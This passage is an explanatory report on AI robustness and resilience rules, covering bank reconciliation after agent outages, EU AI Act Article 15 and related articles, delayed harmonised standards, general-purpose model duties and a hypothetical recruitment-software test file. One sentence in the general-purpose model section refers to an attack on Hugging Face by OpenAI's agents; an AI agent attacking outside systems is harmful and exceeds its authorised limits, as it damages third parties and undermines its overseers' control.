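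Before any action is retried, the bank has to work out which actions were completed, a process called *reconciliation*. The bank lists every action that the agent started but never received confirmation for, and compares the list with the other party's records and with what employees did by hand. It then checks that the original approval is still valid, because a customer may have cancelled a payment in the meantime. The agent can do much of this work with read-only access to the records. A person should decide the cases where the records disagree.

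Engineers can reduce the risk by making requests *idempotent*, so that sending one twice has the same effect as sending it once. Each payment request carries a unique number, and if the receiving system has already processed that number, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. But receiving systems don't keep these numbers forever. If one deletes them after 24 hours, an agent that retries after an outage as long as Microsoft's could pay twice. The protection also fails if the restarted agent plans its task again and gives an old payment a new number.

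The bank must be able to restrict the agent while the supplier is still down. If employees log in to the agent, its off switch and the backup system through the same identity service, one failure can lock them out of all three. Eurasia Review suggests a test that any buyer could run before signing a contract. The vendor simulates an order that the supplier accepts but doesn't confirm. An employee checks the order by another route, and the vendor then reconnects the agent. The agent passes if the buyer ends up with exactly one order.

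### Capacity or paperwork

The UK method avoids Woods's main objection to rules that dictate how people work, because it requires a result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. It can also protect spare capacity from cost-cutting. A manager who wants to keep 25 people in the contact centre has a stronger case if cutting to eight would put the bank in breach of its own tolerance.

The survey suggests that firms find it easier to produce documents than to build capacity. While 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, monitoring after deployment was much less common than checks before it. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Only 24% relied on deep technical understanding of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. A contract can secure compensation after an outage,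 but the firm still needs a way to answer customers' messages while the system is down.

These figures do not show that the rules have failed. The detailed answers came from 105 firms that chose to take part, and nobody knows how they would have prepared without the rules. A good policy can also be the first step towards a real fallback. But firms set their own tolerances, so unless its supervisor objects, a bank could choose one so generous that it never has to spend anything.

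Supervisors can encourage banks to build the capacity to handle outages, rather than just produce paperwork, by asking for evidence of that capacity. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise, and plans no new rules for this. The FCA could use its existing powers to ask a bank for the results of its last unannounced drill, including how many customers got help, how long they waited and what employees had to improvise. If the invented bank also had to report how many people could answer urgent messages without the assistant, its supervisor would learn of the cut from 25 people to eight before the next outage.

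## What the EU AI Act requires under the name of robustness

Resilience rules for banks apply to a service, whatever technology the bank uses to provide it. The EU's 2024 AI Act, which covers most of the economy, regulates AI systems themselves. Its main rule on robustness, Article 15, applies only to *high-risk* systems. According to Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, these include software that sifts CVs, scores applicants for credit, marks exams or helps run energy and water supplies. They also include safety components in products such as medical devices.

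Even if the incidents described so far had happened in the EU, Article 15 would probably not have applied to the systems involved. Robotaxis come under separate vehicle laws, which are to include similar requirements later. Coding agents, general chatbots and trading algorithms are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even though they can do a lot of damage.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the Act's list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

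A system already on the market before the requirements apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. One unit lawfully sold or put into use before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A company could launch recruitment software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption rewards companies for leaving a design alone, even though a model can degrade unnoticed if nobody updates it. The effect will depend largely on whether supervisors treat ordinary retraining as a significant change.

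### Article 15, phrase by phrase

The Act does not define robustness, and it uses the word more broadly than engineers do. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its life. A further paragraph deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings. It mixes firm duties with suggestions:

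| Subject | What the article provides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and faults | Systems "shall be as resilient as possible", through technical and organisational measures | Binding |
| Redundancy | Robustness "may be achieved" this way, including with backup or fail-safe plans | Optional |
| Systems that go on learning | Developers must remove harmful feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible | Binding |
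| Accuracy | The instructions must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it | Binding |
| Benchmarks | The Commission must encourage ways to measure robustness | Binding on the Commission, with no deadline |

Because redundancy is optional, a company can comply without a backup if it protects the system in another way. This is sensible because a compulsory second model would often make the same mistakes as the first. But a company with no backup, fail-safe plan or alternative protection would struggle to argue that its system was as resilient as possible.

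artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* shows what the lawmakers meant by a fail-safe plan. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but do not create duties. This one describes mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when something abnormal happens or when it goes outside set boundaries. Recruitment software could stop ranking applications in a language its developers never tested, for example. The recital does not discuss fail-operational designs, although a system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid may need a backup that can take over at once.

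The rule on feedback loops concerns systems that learn from the results of their own decisions. Suppose a bank's model refuses credit to most people who have recently changed jobs. The bank never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its new training data contain few examples that could correct the model. After each round of retraining, the model may become more confident in the same mistake.

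### Providers, deployers and the power to stop

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Article 15 falls mainly on the provider. Several other articles determine what happens before and after a failure:

| Article | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Provider |
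| 14 | Design the system so that a person can oversee it and bring it to a safe stop | Provider |
| 20 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply, and inform deployers | Provider |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, and suspend use if the system may be dangerous | Deployer |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Provider |
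| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Mainly the provider |

Article 15 lets a provider choose not to build an automatic fail-safe, but Article 14 requires it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to give people a stop button or something similar. The Act does not require an ordinary deployer to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand once the system stops. An employer could switch off its recruitment software on the first day of a fault and leave thousands of applications unread. Financial rules require banks to plan for that, but most other deployers don't have to.

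Under Article 73, the provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider could have to report that its recruitment system discriminates against disabled applicants.

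Monitoring under Article 72 should help providers notice such incidents. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the provider's monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now fit the plan to their product, but supervisors may find it harder to compare different companies' plans.

Article 99 lets authorities fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size up. For a company in that group with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million.

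### How words become tests

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisor for AI, offers practical advice on the article in a robustness guideline that is not legally binding. The guideline came out of a pilot scheme with companies. It recommends that a provider set objectives and choose measures, plan and run experiments, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider returns to whichever earlier step needs correcting.

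One of the guideline's examples is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. The testers take reports that officers have already classified, change 5% of the words at random, and check how the system's answers vary. The worst error is to classify a true report as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly.

Another example concerns missing data in a system that recommends employees for promotion. If one of the system's several data sources fails, an employee may look weaker than a colleague with a complete record. AESIA suggests that the system list everyone with less information than average so that staff can fill the gaps. It also suggests a second ranking that estimates the missing information from employees with complete records. The list is safer, because someone whose record is thin due to parental leave may differ from colleagues with full records, and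 an estimate could make a broken data connection harder to notice.

The guideline is stricter than the Act about shutting a system down. If robustness falls too far, the system should alert the people responsible, and if nobody responds within a safe time, it should shut itself down. Deployers should learn to read the robustness measures, report errors to the provider and know the backup plans. For new versions, the guideline recommends releasing them first to a small group of users (a canary release).

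It sets no pass marks, because the right measure depends on the system's purpose. Some of its advice is also weak. For example, it points providers to ethical software licences as a form of certification, but these licences restrict how people may use a program and don't show how well it handles faults.

Most robustness tests compare a system's performance on ordinary data with its performance on data that the testers have changed:

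loss of performance = result on ordinary data − result on changed data

The testers might add noise, such as typing errors, or delete some of the information. They might also use data from a different population, such as applicants from another country. AESIA distinguishes such changes in the inputs from changes in the correct answer for the same input, as when an employer starts to accept an apprenticeship in place of a degree. Altering old applications will not reveal the second kind of change, because the old answers are out of date.

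Small changes in how a message is written can affect a language model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages by adding typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language, without changing the medical facts. This made the models they tested about 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Newer models may do better, but a provider can run the same kind of test on them.

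### A compliance file for recruitment software

A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applications. The software uses another developer's language model, and employers normally read only the top fifth of the applications. The company tests the software on applications from 800 people whom experienced recruiters consider well qualified, and it shortlists 720 of them (90%).

Before running further tests, the company decides that no fault may lower this figure by more than 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, it applies the limit to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the drop.

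| Fault | Test | Limit | Result | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and bad scans | Change 5% of the words | 5 points lost | 700 of 800, a loss of 2.5 points | None needed |
| Missing employment dates | Delete the dates | 5 points lost | 560 of 800, a loss of 20 points | A recruiter reads every application without dates |
| Training in another country | Use 200 other qualified applicants | 5 points lost | 150 of 200, a loss of 15 points | A recruiter reads these applications until a new version passes |
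| Loss of the language model | Recruiters handle a week's applications without it | 10 working days | 7 working days | Recruiters read all applications |
| Feedback from earlier choices | Recruiters read 500 rejected applications | 15 good applicants | 10 good applicants | The company stops retraining and investigates |

The software passes the first test, but by less than it seems to. The typing errors removed 32 qualified people from the shortlist and added 12 others, a net loss of 20, and the confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.9 to 4.1 points. If the company had chosen a limit of 3 points, it would have needed about 8,400 qualified applicants instead of 800 to pass with the same error rates. A strict limit is therefore of little use unless the company can collect enough data to test it. The file should also record that typing errors changed the result for 44 people, which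 the net loss doesn't show.

The third test shows why a company should report each group's results separately. If it had combined the 200 applicants who trained abroad with the other 800, the software would have shortlisted 870 of 1,000, or 87%. The average would have fallen by only 3 points, although a quarter of the qualified people who trained abroad missed the shortlist.

The software fails on applications without employment dates because it treats a missing date as missing experience. The remedy is to have a recruiter read those applications, and only the employer can supply one. If the employer receives 5,000 applications a month and 8% have no dates, the recruiter has to read 400, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. The provider can put this review in the instructions, and an employer that ignores that instruction breaches its own duty under Article 26.

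The sample of rejected applications addresses the feedback loop. Employers hire from the shortlist, so a model trained only on the people they hired learns little about the applicants it wrongly rejected. Finding ten good applicants among 500 rejected ones suggests about 200 in every 10,000 rejected. The recruiters' judgments also provide training examples that the model's own choices would have excluded.

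As evidence, the company keeps the test applications, both sets of scores, the version of the software, and a dated record of the limits. It should also keep the failed tests, because they explain why the instructions send some applications to a recruiter. For most uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance, so an outside expert may never read the file unless an authority asks for it after a complaint or incident.

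### The standards that should fill in the details

The Act relies on *harmonised standards* to translate its general requirements into technical ones. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider who follows such a standard has a *presumption of conformity*, once the Commission has approved the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities would then have to prove that the provider's system does not comply. This gives companies certainty, but if a standard is too weak, the presumption would also protect inadequate systems that meet it.

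The draft standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2, which AESIA expects to become the basis for assessing both. *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's page on an identical national version, records that the comment period closed on 6 January 2026. By June, the page did not yet mark the standard as harmonised.

The timetable for the standards has slipped repeatedly. The whole set was originally due in April 2025, and the deadline was later moved to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025, the standards bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, hoping to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CADE's *Commission prepares fallback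 guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several are now expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission is preparing guidelines in case they are late again. If the standards arrive in April 2027, a provider of recruitment software would have about eight months to test its product against the new standard before the rules apply.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group concerned with AI standards, attributes part of the trouble to disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation. He says that finishing quickly conflicts with producing standards that are technically sound and widely supported. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had also questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the range of experts on their AI committee. Those questions matter because the committee's choices will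 in practice determine how much robustness the law requires.

### General-purpose models

A company that builds on another developer's model depends on what that developer tells it. The Act has separate rules for providers of *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone them. All providers must document their models, though those that release a model under an open licence have lighter duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing *systemic risk*, must also evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

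The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed, describes how to meet these duties. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a framework for assessing severe risks and reports to the EU's AI Office on each model. The developer's safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. The Code gives staged access as one possible safeguard. For example, a developer might start with vetted users and admit others after monitoring the results.

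The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which can include a cyberattack by the model or the theft of its weights. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would fit that description more easily than California's definition of a reportable incident, if the duty covers a model still being tested.

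Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Union notes that such codes have "limited legal effect". They do not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, although a provider can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so.

These duties mostly concern the harm a model might do and offer little protection if it suddenly becomes unavailable. The recruitment company would need a contract that entitles it to advance notice of changes. The Act helps in part by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help needed for compliance. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. But a contract cannot guarantee notice of a sudden suspension like that of Claude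 Fable 5, so the company also needs recruiters who can read applications themselves.

### Voluntary frameworks and the Montana law

The United States has relied more on voluntary guidance, chiefly the *AI Risk Management Framework* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST cannot penalise companies that ignore it. The framework groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. On some points it is more specific than Article 15. It recommends that organisations demonstrate that a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and that they decide who is responsible for switching off a system that performs badly.

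ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including its policies, responsibilities and regular reviews. A company can pay an independent auditor to certify that it complies. The certificate does not show how a particular product performs when employment dates are missing, nor does it guarantee compliance with the Act. The European Commission judged that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

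Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) makes these voluntary documents part of a legal duty. The original bill would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. It also called for a fallback and a yearly test. The legislature removed the shutdown duty before passing the bill. The enacted version requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. A power company could comply by writing a sensible policy, even if it never practised running its network without the AI system, as the original bill would have required.

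### Is the wording too vague to enforce?

Critics of the EU approach can object that almost every important word in Article 15 is vague. "Appropriate" does not specify a level. A literal reading of "as resilient as possible" would require providers to keep improving a system indefinitely, because engineers can always make it slightly more resilient by spending more money. If a court instead reads the phrase as "as resilient as is reasonable", the supervisor has to prove that a further precaution was reasonable, which will be hard without a standard. Teichmann observes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. The Act leaves some of the value judgements to developers, and standards bodies and regulators have to work out acceptable levels over time. Both decisions are partly political, but voters have little influence over a technical committee.

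The best defence of the wording is that one law has to cover CV sorting, medical devices and water supplies. A loss of 5 percentage points may be tolerable in an initial screening of job applicants, but not in software that controls an insulin pump. The EU could put precise figures, such as an alert within five seconds, into its rules for trading algorithms because those rules cover one industry whose systems do similar things. Standards bodies can also revise a test more easily than a parliament can amend a law. Adam Leon Smith adds that the EU is asking for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. If lawmakers had written numbers into the Act in 2024, they would often have been guessing.

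The defence of the Act's open wording depends on the standards being ready, and so far they are late. The EU gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months. During that delay, the open wording will protect people less than an imperfect test that companies could already have run.

The article is still easier to enforce than its critics suggest, because Article 9 requires the provider to set its measures and thresholds before testing. A supervisor might not be able to prove that the recruitment company's limit of 5 points was too generous. But it could easily prove that a competitor had never tested for missing data, had chosen its limit after seeing the results, or had sold a version that failed its own test. It could also ask the company to repeat a test in front of an inspector.

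Companies could respond by setting limits so loose that their systems always meet them. A standard can make this harder without setting the same limit for every product. It could list the faults that every recruitment system must be tested against, prescribe how to alter the test applications, and require all providers to report their results in the same form. If nineteen companies allowed a loss of 5 points when dates are missing and the twentieth allowed 25, the supervisor could see the difference and ask the twentieth to explain it.
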